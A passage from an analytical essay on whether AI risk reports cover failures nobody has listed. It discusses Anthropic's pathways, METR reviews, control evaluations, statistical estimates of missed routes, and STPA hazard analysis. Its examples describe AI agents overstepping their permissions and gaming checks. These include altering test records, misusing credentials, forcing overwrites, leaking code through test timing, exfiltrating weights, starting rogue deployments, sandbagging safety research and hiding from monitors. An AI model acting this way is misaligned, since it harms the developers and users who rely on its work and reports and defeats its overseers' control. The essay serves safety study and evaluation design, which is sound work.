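Outside reviewers can therefore widen a list, although most of METR's additions were close to something Anthropic had already described. METR's agreement that the pathways were sufficient was informed by unpublished evidence, but it is still a judgment and not a measurement of how much the list covers. METR also recommended a broad analysis of how Anthropic uses AI internally, what opportunities for sabotage this creates, and how often warning signs occur. This might provide better evidence, because it would start from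 the actual work and could turn up outcomes and settings that the pathways omit.

### Broad and narrow outcomes

Supporters of control can reply that outcomes are fewer and more stable than methods. Anthropic kept eight of its nine pathways in February, even though it was assessing a new model with new monitors and had lowered some of its ratings. This is only modest evidence of stability, because the same company wrote both lists and could reuse its earlier work.

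"Model weights leave the company" is a good example of a stable, narrow outcome. Weights are very large files, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive parts of its network. If, for illustration, the limit were 10 megabytes per second and the weights took up 2 terabytes, copying them would take about 56 hours by any route subject to the limit, including routes nobody has thought of. Evaluators could easily score this outcome by checking whether a complete copy has arrived outside the company.

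Under the same limit, a 200-kilobyte strategy memo would get out in a fiftieth of a second. The evaluators also wouldn't count the leak, because a memo isn't a copy of the weights.

They could define the outcome as "any unauthorised action" instead. This would cover the leaked memo, the altered test records and some things Opus 4.6 did in real use. Anthropic reports that the model very rarely tried to overwrite the main version of a code base by force, or used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. Anthropic found no actions in real use that would contribute significantly to any of its pathways, so an evaluation that scored only those pathways would not have counted these incidents.

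But evaluators would often disagree about what counts as unauthorised. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a broken program working, and the agent finds a password in a settings file and uses it. One evaluator might say the instruction covered this, and another might call it a violation.

Scoring mistakes also weaken the statistical result. Suppose the red team runs 300 trials and never does anything unauthorised, but the evaluators wrongly mark 2 percent of harmless runs as violations. On average, they would record about six violations. That would raise the 95 percent upper limit on the red team's success rate from 1 percent to about 4 percent, even though the safeguards are just as good. Evaluators could recheck the six runs and dismiss them, but then the result would depend on how they judged the doubtful cases.

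A broad definition raises more false alarms in live use. Anthropic's monitor of Claude Code already flagged about 10,000 items a week in early 2026. Anthropic used another model to remove common false positives and software to summarise the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Spending three minutes on each original flag would take 500 hours a week, or more than 12 full-time reviewers. A monitor looking for any unauthorised action would probably flag many more items. Reviewers who dismissed harmless alerts all day might also become careless, as Anthropic's users did when approving commands.

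A broad definition does have one advantage over even a longer list, because evaluators don't have to imagine every harm before the test. They can decide afterwards whether a strange result matters, as long as somebody looks at it.

Even a definition as broad as "any unauthorised action" leaves out some failures. A model might deliberately do mediocre safety research, the first pathway on both of Anthropic's lists, without ever exceeding its permissions. The definition also depends on what somebody decided to authorise, so any mistake in the permissions carries over into the scoring.

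METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single outcome, a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The definition doesn't specify how the deployment began or what the agents are doing. METR also considered how well a rogue deployment could withstand different levels of security and monitoring. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

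Anthropic's corresponding pathway is narrower, because it covers only unauthorised copies that keep running. Anthropic classes copies that last less than a few days as targeted sabotage. METR graded the outcome, which lets evaluators count small cases without treating them as catastrophes. But METR's definition would not cover an authorised agent that alters test records either, because that is not a rogue deployment.

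A developer could combine the two approaches by using a few narrow outcomes to calculate limits and applying a broad definition to a random sample of runs that people read in full. The sample wouldn't support a tight limit on risk, but it might reveal an outcome that belongs on the list. It would also take very little effort to ask the red team, after each campaign, what harm it could have done that nobody was counting.

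The objection does not undermine the argument about unforeseen methods, because evaluators can count leaked code however it got out. But it does refute any claim to cover unforeseen outcomes in general. A developer can partly answer it with intermediate outcomes and broad definitions, but evaluators will still not count harms that fit neither.

Broad definitions don't help with unforeseen settings. If the evaluators leave the public status page out of their copy of the company's systems, the timing trick will fail in every test, however well they define a leak.

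## The case for keeping the list and arguing separately about the rest

A developer can keep a list of outcomes that it admits is incomplete if it argues separately that the risk from everything else is small. Anthropic took this approach in its risk report of August 2026. The chapter on misalignment is mostly about eight pathways, as in February, but Anthropic now includes a separate term in the calculation for the risk outside them and defends a separate claim about that risk.

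Arguing separately about the unlisted failures is better than leaving them out, but it is hard to argue that a risk is small when nobody can describe it. Anthropic relies on having searched well for pathways to failure and on its models being bad at hiding what they do. A developer could also try to estimate statistically how much a search missed, though this works better for accidents than for a hostile model.

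### How Anthropic divides the harm

Anthropic wants to limit the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, counting only harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. Its definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the main models are Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic does not plan to release.

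Anthropic divides the total into three parts. In simplified notation,

*R* = *C* + *U* + *E*.

Harm from unintended misalignment is *C* if it comes through one of the eight covered pathways and *U* if it comes through any other. *E* is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately engineered, for example by tampering with training data.

The covered part splits again according to the type of misalignment behind the harm:

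*C* = *K* + *P* + *D*.

*K* comes from known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think its models have. *P* comes from unknown misalignment that is pervasive, so that it would affect the model across a broad range of inputs. *D* comes from unknown misalignment that depends on context and appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Each of these terms is a product:

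probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent.

The table gives Anthropic's ratings, with the numbered claims that support them.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (*K*) | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive (*P*) | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
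| Unknown and context-dependent (*D*) | Rated jointly with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his critique of the document, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the equations for the covered part as accounting identities, true by definition because every case must fall into one of the categories. They would be more useful if somebody could measure the terms, but Anthropic rates them in words, which are hard to add up.

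Even so, the equations can expose a mistake. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". But it had rated *E* as "low", and a sum of harms can't be smaller than its largest part. Mowshowitz therefore objects that the overall rating could never have been below "low".

### The argument that the list is good enough

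Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", where threat modeling means working out in advance how harm could happen. This is Anthropic's argument that *U* is low. Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe, and the eight pathways cover the possibilities it found. For each pathway, it argues that the harm is unlikely or that its safeguards would stop it.

The pathways on the list are intermediate steps that many different disasters would have to pass through. The list has also barely changed since October 2025, and if capable people kept looking and found nothing new, that is some evidence that there isn't much left to find. Dismissing the list as "what we could think of" would therefore be a little unfair.

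How well Claim 7 is supported depends on how thoroughly the developer searched for new pathways. A developer could make the claim much stronger by publishing who looked, how long they spent, and which candidates they rejected and why. Anthropic spends about two pages on this claim, compared with nine on its claim about covert abilities and twelve on its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The four headings in its limitations section all concern what the models might be like or might be able to do, and none covers the possibility that the list of pathways is incomplete.

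The list also supports part of the argument about covered harm. Claim 5 includes an argument that safeguards would probably prevent irreversible harm from internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considers only two pathways to such harm, a model copying itself out of the company and an unauthorised copy persisting inside it, and cites Claim 7 to justify this. If there is another pathway to irreversible harm, Claim 5 is weaker too.

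METR examined this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). METR's agreement adds fairly little support for Claim 7, because reviewers working only from a finished report can judge whether its list looks sensible but can't easily discover what the list omits.

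### Testing a list with pathways the designers haven't seen

Mowshowitz makes a more specific objection to Claim 7. Suppose a developer lists eight dangers and shows that it has dealt with all of them. This is evidence about a ninth danger only if the eight are a "held out test set", meaning that the developer didn't have them in mind when it designed the safeguards.

The phrase comes from machine learning. Researchers keep some examples out of a model's training and test the model on those, because it could do well on the training examples just by memorising them. Anthropic's pathways are more like training examples, because Anthropic instructs its internal monitors to look for anything that contributes to one of the eight. The monitors also look for broader problems, such as deceiving users or avoiding observation, so they may well catch some unlisted pathways, but no one can infer how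 many from their success on the listed ones.

A developer could measure this directly:

1. The developer freezes its safeguards, including the monitors' instructions.
2. People who have seen neither the safeguards nor the list write down their own pathways to catastrophe. A referee removes any that the developer had already listed.
3. A red team attacks through the old pathways and the new ones, putting the same effort into each.
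4. The developer compares how often the safeguards stop the two sets of attacks.

Suppose the safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks on the listed pathways. If they also stop 92 percent of attacks on the new ones, the list was representative in the sense Anthropic needs. If they stop only 40 percent of attacks on the new ones, the safeguards fit the list too closely, and Claim 7 fails.

The number of new pathways matters more than the number of attacks on each. Suppose the outsiders write eight pathways, and the safeguards reliably stop attacks on all of them. If the eight are a random sample of what such people would write, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of pathways that get through is still 31 percent. To lower that limit to 5 percent, the outsiders would have to write 59 pathways and the safeguards would have to stop all of them, but few groups could come up with 59 distinct pathways.

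Each pathway can also be used as a test only once. After the developer adjusts its safeguards in response to a failure, that pathway becomes a training example, and the next test needs new pathways.

A version that takes less work uses the existing list. The developer removes one of the eight pathways from the monitors' instructions, tests the monitors on attacks of that kind, and repeats this for the other seven. The result would probably be too optimistic, since the people who wrote the remaining instructions knew about all eight. The leaks pathway that Anthropic dropped in February might make a good ninth test, if the current monitors no longer look specifically for leaks.

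In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warns that misalignment could spread between AI systems while they are in use. It finds that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos is the only company risk report to have explicitly discussed this. Redwood expects the risk to grow as developers let models keep more memory from one task to the next. A developer that hasn't yet designed anything to address this problem could test how well its existing safeguards handle it before adding it to its list.

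Passing such a test would be good evidence about pathways that people can imagine but the developer had not listed, and much weaker evidence about pathways that wouldn't occur to anyone.

### An argument that doesn't depend on the route

Anthropic's Claim 1 is more promising for unforeseen failures. The claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which means they probably can't deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit the harm they do. The evidence is that the models perform poorly in tests of hidden reasoning and concealed action.

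If the claim is true, harm is limited across many routes at once. For example, if the coding agent that leaks code through the timing of its test runs were bad at concealment, it would probably reveal the plan in its written reasoning or make the strange timing conspicuous. A monitor could then flag the leak even though nobody had thought of that trick. It could catch some outcomes that aren't on any list in the same way.

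Claim 1 is partly an inability argument, because much of the protection comes from the fact that even the model's best strategy is poor. That protection will shrink as models improve. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

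Claim 1 also helps less with unforeseen failures than it might appear to, because a harmful action can be completely visible and still not look harmful. If the coding agent writes "tidying up old test records" and then alters them, it has hidden nothing, but a monitor looking for leaks and hidden flaws may not flag the change. Mowshowitz suggests that monitors should also report anything they can't explain, even if it doesn't resemble a known problem. This would help with odd behaviour, but the altered records might look ordinary.

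Somebody also has to act on the warning in time. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, an alert the next morning is too late to prevent that deletion, though it is useful for preventing a second one.

### What falls if Claim 1 is false

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. They would fail because much of the report uses the absence of bad signs as evidence of safety.

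An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model is pervasively misaligned. If such a model would give itself away 98 percent of the time, and a well-behaved model never raises a false alarm, then a clean record reduces the chance to

(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose a misaligned model hid well enough to give itself away only 10 percent of the time. The same clean record would then reduce the chance of misalignment only to about 4.5 percent, 43 times the original estimate. A model that hides well would also be harder to stop. If the safeguards fail to prevent 90 percent of the harm instead of 30 percent, the expected harm triples, to almost 130 times the original estimate.

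Multiplying several small factors is reassuring when they could be wrong for different reasons. In this case one mistake changes two of them. It affects the claims in different ways:

- Claim 2, on known misalignment, becomes weaker. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour it has seen comes mostly from models trying too hard to complete their tasks. That may be true of what it has seen, but there could be worse behaviour behind it.
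- Claim 3 loses most of its support, because it relies heavily on Anthropic not having seen pervasive misalignment in earlier models or in its assessments of the current ones. Evidence about the training process itself partly survives.
- Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, has similar support and was already less certain. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe. This still helps if the model's measured abilities are its real ones.
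- Claims 5 and 6, on preventing the harm, would largely fail. Anthropic reasons that a model would probably have to make several attempts, that many would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would respond after catching one. A model with strong covert capabilities could choose its moment and try only once.
- Claim 8, on engineered misalignment, partly survives. Anthropic argues that few people would want to cause a catastrophe this way, which doesn't depend on what the model can hide. It also argues that tampering would be difficult to get past its checks, and that would be less convincing.

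Claim 7 can be true even if Claim 1 is false, since a list of pathways could be complete whether or not models can hide their intentions. But the developer would lose its main protection against an incomplete list. Some hard limits, such as a cap on how fast data can leave the network, would remain because they work even if the model hides its intentions.

### Asking about the agent instead of the route

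METR's *Frontier Risk Report* organises its evidence differently, by the means, motive and opportunity of AI agents inside the companies METR assessed. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards.

These questions roughly match the factors in Anthropic's products, but they don't start from a list of pathways. They are attractive for dealing with unforeseen failures because, in principle, an agent that lacks one of the three, such as a motive to do harm, can't deliberately cause serious harm by any route.

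Evaluators need to specify an outcome before they can assess whether an agent has the means and opportunity to cause it. An agent might have every opportunity to alter test records but none to copy its own weights. METR assessed only rogue deployments, so it would have to assess means and opportunity again for any other outcome.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the motive and the ability to start a small rogue deployment, so reassurance had to come from each company's own security and monitoring.

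The approach can also help find things that lists omit. METR assessed companies instead of single models, drew on non-public information from four of them, and designed an exercise it could repeat periodically. An outside assessor can notice something that one company has seen and the other three haven't. However, the companies had to approve the release of non-public information, so a surprise at one of them wouldn't necessarily reach the public.

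### How nuclear engineers treat the remainder

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have argued about what their lists leave out. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study that estimated the risk of reactor accidents. Its analysts drew event trees, which start from something like a broken pipe and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. They used fault trees to work out how each system could fail. They then added up the probabilities of all the sequences that ended in a serious accident, so the total left out any sequence they hadn't drawn.

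The commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group's 1978 report praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. It also said that event trees and fault trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts can, however, show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions. Claim 7 is an attempt to show the same thing about AI.

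A few months later, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. WASH-1400 had already identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, but regulators had paid more attention to large pipe breaks. Not every disaster should be blamed on an incomplete list, because people can also neglect what is already on it.

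The commission's later guidance, NUREG-1855 (2009), calls this problem completeness uncertainty and separates it from uncertainty about the numbers in a model and about whether the model is right. Completeness uncertainty includes sources of risk that analysts know about but have left out, such as fires in a study that covers only equipment failures. Analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk from these with a rough, pessimistic calculation. Anthropic's deliberate exclusions are similar, and Anthropic could set upper limits for them in the same way.

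Analysts can't do that for contributors nobody has identified. Nuclear regulators deal with these mainly by requiring several independent layers of protection and generous safety margins, and by monitoring how plants perform. A containment building, for example, helps hold in radioactive material from many kinds of accident, including some that analysts didn't foresee. Regulators don't normally claim to know how much risk the unidentified contributors add.

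### Counting incidents that happened only once

Statisticians have ways to estimate how much a search has missed. Alan Turing developed one of them during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the software company has a log of 200 incidents involving its agents, sorted by type. Some types appear dozens of times, and 12 appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of incidents:

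12 / 200 = 6%.

If an incident's type appears only once in the log of 200, that incident would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199. This is true of 12 incidents, so about 6 percent of incidents are surprises at this stage. The company should expect about three of the next 50 incidents to be of types that aren't in the log.

This is an estimate of part of the remainder, from data many companies already have. It would also be worth tracking over time. If the figure stays at 6 percent as the log grows, the company is still discovering new types as fast as before and should be wary of claims that the list is nearly complete.

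The estimate depends on how the company sorts its incidents. If one analyst treats deleted backups, deleted test records and deleted customer files as three types, and another calls them all "deleted data", the second will find fewer types that occurred only once. If there are 4 such types instead of 12, the estimate falls to 2 percent, although the agents are no safer. The company should settle its categories before it counts. It can also log only the incidents it notices, so a harm that nobody recognises will never appear as a new type.

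A more basic problem is that the method assumes the next incident is drawn from the same source as the previous 200. This may be roughly true of accidents with the same agent doing the same work. It's false of a hostile model that can guess what the safeguards cover, because such a model would look for a route that isn't on the list. Suppose a tenth of future incidents are deliberate attacks, and every attack uses a new type of route. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is then

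0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 100% = 15.4%.

The average hides the important part, which is that for attacks the figure is 100 percent. No log of accidents can reveal this.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found a milder form of this problem in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Even after a long run without an error, the next input might reveal one, and the paper calls the chance of this the residual risk. Testers can't estimate it directly from an error-free run. But they can estimate the chance that the next input will reach code that no earlier input has reached, and Böhme and colleagues use this as an upper limit on the residual risk.

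The Good–Turing method works reasonably well for a fuzzer that generates every input in the same way. A greybox fuzzer, however, keeps the inputs that reached new code and produces variations on them, so its chance of finding a particular error rises over time. Böhme and colleagues found that the usual estimators then substantially understate the risk. A tester who trusted those estimates might stop a campaign that needed to be orders of magnitude longer.

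They developed estimators that correct for this, which they could do because they knew how the fuzzer learns and could watch a very large number of runs. A developer has neither advantage with a hostile model, which might change its approach for reasons nobody can see and might make only a few attempts. Unlike the fuzzer, the model might also try to avoid being counted.

### Comparing two searches

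The other method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and releases them, then sees what fraction of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect a program separately.

For AI, two teams could search separately for routes to serious harm. Suppose the first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 routes are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of the routes there are. If its 15 routes are half of the total, the total is 30:

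20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 25 different routes, which leaves about 5 that neither found. If they had found only 5 routes in common, the estimate would have been 60 routes in total, with 30 unfound. The smaller the overlap, the more alarming the result, even if both teams produced long lists.

This gives developers a good reason to commission separate searches and publish how much their findings overlap. Anthropic has done something close to commissioning a separate search. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member tested Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. To estimate how many remain, an outsider would also need to know how many vulnerabilities were on Anthropic's own list and how many of those the tester found again.

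But the calculation assumes that each team is equally likely to find any of the routes, and that the teams search independently. People who trained in the same field, read the same papers and use the same AI tools will tend to find the same routes. Suppose there are 60 routes, but only 30 would ever occur to people with this background. The two teams find 20 and 15 of those 30, with 10 in common. The calculation still gives 30 routes in total and 5 unfound, because it estimates only how many routes people like this can think of. The true number unfound is 35.

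The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies the code and the other studies how staff use the agent, they will find few routes in common, which inflates the estimate. An estimate that is too high is safer than one that is too low, but it could lead a developer to spend months looking for routes that don't exist. It is probably best to give both teams the whole problem and choose people with very different backgrounds. A fraud investigator and a security engineer might share fewer blind spots than two security engineers.

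Even an accurate count of the unfound routes would be a poor measure of the risk from a hostile model, which needs only one. If the model is better than both teams at finding routes, it will tend to use the five they missed, for the same reason that it would avoid the types of incident in the company's log.

### How bad the missing routes are

Neither method measures severity. Five unfound routes could all be minor, or one of them could be the worst in the system. The Good–Turing estimate has the same limitation, because it gives the chance of a surprise but not its severity.

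Past surprises can be a poor guide to how severe future ones will be. Suppose that 99 percent of new types of incident cost the software company $10,000 each, and 1 percent cost $1 billion. The average cost of a new type is then about $10 million, nearly all of it from the rare disasters. But if the company looks at the 12 types that appear once in its log, there is an 89 percent chance that all 12 cost only $10,000. It would then estimate the average at $10,000, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000.

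A developer can limit the severity of unforeseen failures directly. If an agent that makes payments can't move more than $10,000 a day, no trick that goes through the payment system can cost more than that in a day, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The cap doesn't limit harm that bypasses the payment system, such as when an agent changes the account details on invoices that people later pay by hand.

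## The case for deriving hazards from the whole system

A cap on the agent's payments doesn't cover a clerk who pays an altered invoice by hand. Many safety engineers would say that the company has defined its system too narrowly. In their view, a developer has to identify hazards anyway, so it should use a systematic method that covers people, the organisation and software together, and keep applying it for as long as the system is in use.

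*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives detailed instructions for one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Traditional methods mostly look for ways each component could fail, while STPA also looks for accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took these cars on ferries, the device worked as designed and disabled the cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks came.

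### The four stages of STPA

In the first stage, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or leaked secrets. The analysts then work out which hazards could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. It must also be something the designers can control and never want to happen. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards a city is not, because the designers can't control the wind.

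This definition is narrower than the ISO/IEC one. The AI agent that can change a bank's payment software wouldn't count as a hazard, because the bank gave it that permission on purpose. The STPA hazard would be something like "the bank makes payments that its customers did not authorise". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components in hazards, because this makes other causes easy to overlook. They also recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards.

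The second stage is to diagram who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. STPA calls these commands control actions. The controllers that give them can be people, teams or programs, so "control" has a much broader meaning here than in "control evaluation". Each controller acts on a picture of the situation, called its process model, which may be wrong.

The third stage asks four questions about every control action. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, words the third as "too early, too late, out of order". For the software company with the coding agent, one control action is an engineer suspending the agent. The answers might look like this:

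| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer leaves the agent running while it leaks code |
| Given wrongly | The engineer suspends the agent halfway through a database repair, which corrupts the data |
| Wrong time or order | The engineer suspends the agent after the code has already left |
| Wrong duration | The engineer lets the agent restart before anyone has found the leak |

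In the fourth stage, the analysts look for reasons each of these might happen. For example, the engineer might restart the agent because the alerts have stopped, even though they stopped only because a suspended agent does nothing to trigger them. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a more formal version of this stage that often catches previously unknown flaws, though its extra steps take longer to teach.

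### STPA applied to a control safety case

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a control safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched. The case concerns a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak sensitive code. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then analyzed one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. Mylius developed four of the resulting unsafe control actions as a cross-section, without claiming that they were the most important.

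In one scenario, the team responsible for the safeguards detects an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down because the company is under commercial pressure to finish high-priority research. Mylius suggests several reasons for the delay. The team might believe that closer monitoring is enough, or security staff might lack the authority to overrule research managers. The people deciding might also underestimate the damage a leak would do.

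The earlier formula for repeated attempts shows how much this could matter, because it assumed that the developer always acts after catching one. Suppose the developer does so only with probability *d* each time, and otherwise lets the model try again. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer stops the model is then

*s* / (*s* + *cd*).

With the earlier rates of 1 percent for success and 60 percent for capture, this chance rises from 1.6 percent to 3.2 percent if the developer acts half the time, and to 14.3 percent if it acts one time in ten. The model and the technical safeguards are the same in all three cases. A red team wouldn't normally detect the difference, because the managers who might resist a shutdown don't take part in the test.

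In another scenario, the software that runs the agent sends a command to reset its memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory in place. The design relies on the reset erasing everything, and nothing checks whether it did. The agent could then accumulate sensitive information over many tasks. A red team might find this bug if the test system has it too, but perhaps not if each trial consists of a single task.

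### How good the evidence is

Korbak and colleagues didn't intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that Mylius found gaps in it. Mylius also didn't compare his results with those of equally capable people examining the same sketch without STPA, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

At least one of them had already appeared in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the possibility that a company under pressure would not follow its own emergency protocol. That paper examines a different kind of safety case and doesn't use STPA, although Mylius is a co-author. An experienced security manager might also have thought of that possibility in an afternoon.

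Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people at an AI company analyse a single threat, compare the results with those of the company's current methods, and record the cost. This would be useful, but a randomised comparison would be better. Two groups could spend the same amount of time analysing a system with several planted flaws, with one group using STPA and the other using any method it chose.

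The evidence from other industries is also thinner than the handbook suggests. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. But Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that there have been very few scientific comparisons. The published ones often compared experts in an older method with people new to STPA, which would make STPA look worse than it is.

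Leveson considers a study at a fertiliser plant the best comparison so far. Before the plant opened, an expert team analysed part of it using HAZOP, an established method that examines deviations from intended conditions, such as a pipe with no flow. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to close a gas supply valve in certain circumstances, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate expert team that knew nothing about the fire then analysed the same system with STPA. The researchers found that the two methods agreed on many physical failures and differed most in what HAZOP had not adequately considered.

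The study was careful, but its choice of plant favored STPA, because the fire had already shown that HAZOP missed something there. A fair test would also include plants where engineers had used STPA first and an accident happened anyway.

Mylius also cites practical evidence from a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment was made with hindsight, but Google's reliability engineers took it seriously enough to adopt the method, according to USENIX's *The Evolution of SRE at Google*.

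### Which unforeseen failures STPA can reach

STPA begins with a list of losses, so it still relies on enumeration. But those losses are much more general than the outcomes in a control evaluation, which can make a difference.

Suppose the software company lists "a defective product injures a customer" as a loss. One hazard is then selling an unsafe product. Managers control this by approving or refusing a release, so the analysts ask why managers might approve an unsafe product. One answer is that the test records are wrong. The analysts then ask what could change those records and find that the coding agent can. This leads them to altered test records, which the evaluators had left off their list and can now score in the next control evaluation.

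The analysis might have missed injuries to customers if nobody had listed them as a loss. The six losses in Mylius's study all fall on the AI company, though Mylius notes that a full analysis might include others, such as damage to national security. Leveson and Thomas say that later stages may uncover new hazards, and that analysts should record any losses they deliberately exclude.

Mylius's study is a weak test of whether STPA can find unforeseen outcomes, because Mylius assumed that threat modelling had already produced the 18 hazards. The study shows that STPA can find causes of a known hazard. The four hazards that Mylius prints also all name the agent as the source of the trouble, against the handbook's advice. A hazard worded as "sensitive code leaves the company" would cover an employee who accidentally exposed code by publishing the agent's logs, but "the agent sends sensitive data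 to outsiders" doesn't.

STPA probably works best on unforeseen causes. The four questions don't mention motives, and Leveson writes that the method makes no distinction between intentional and unintentional causes of loss. In the earlier example, the agent posts confidential code to a public help forum because it is stuck on a bug. An analyst asking when it would be unsafe for the agent to post to an outside website could easily identify this case without assuming the agent was hostile.

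Deriving hazards from the whole system can also help with unforeseen settings, if the diagram matches the live system. An analyst who asks when the second model might fail to flag a command would have reason to check whether it reads every command. But if everyone believes it does, the analyst may write that into the diagram as fact.

Something like this happened before the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014, one of Leveson's main examples. The plant's designers and operators believed that a chemical used to warm up the reactor could not react with the catalyst. This had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. The reactor exploded even though the safety equipment worked as designed. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for signs that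 they no longer hold. The software company could continuously measure what share of the agent's commands the second model reads, and investigate whenever this drops below 100 percent.

STPA is less useful against unforeseen methods. An analyst would notice the timing trick only by asking what an outsider could learn from the public status page, and a red team trying to leak code has more reason to ask that. STPA also doesn't produce a success rate. It would make more sense to use STPA to decide what the red team should try to achieve and what the test environment should contain, then let the red team search for methods.

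### Hazards before deployment

Most safety engineers would not be satisfied with a single hazard analysis just before release. Feakins and colleagues object to relying on tests at deployment, and also object that safety cases for the most capable AI models define hazards inconsistently. Some cases count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while others have a wider scope.

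Their example is goal misspecification, in which a developer trains a model towards a goal that differs from what the developer wants. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a flaw can be a hazard regardless of how much damage it might do, and severity is part of the risk. If a developer defines only severe flaws as hazards, nobody may track a flaw that is minor today but would become dangerous in a more capable model. Engineers in other industries keep running records of hazards, called hazard logs, in which they can also assign somebody to deal with each one.

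Feakins and colleagues also want evidence about decisions made during development, such as what data the developer trained the model on. Leveson's practical reason for starting early is that changing a finished complex system is so expensive that there is strong pressure not to find serious problems. The official report on the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that the people assessing the aircraft had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for features that might be unsafe.

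A supporter of control could answer that control arguments ignore the model's development deliberately, because they are supposed to hold however badly training went. That is a fair reply about the model's motives, but people also designed the safeguards and decided what the model could reach. Feakins and colleagues describe an order in which engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and try to make it less likely or less severe only if they can't. If the coding agent doesn't need to edit old test records, the company can remove its permission to do so instead of measuring how often a monitor would catch such edits.

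Feakins and colleagues haven't shown that their approach would find unforeseen failures in AI. Their worked example covers two hazardous events, one involving weapons of mass destruction and one involving a deceptively aligned model, which appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. They present these as two of many but don't derive the rest.

### Deciding when the risk is low enough

Residual risk is the risk left once a developer has done what it can about a hazard. It differs from the remainder, which comes from routes that nobody has named. Safety engineers expect somebody to be responsible for each residual risk and to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

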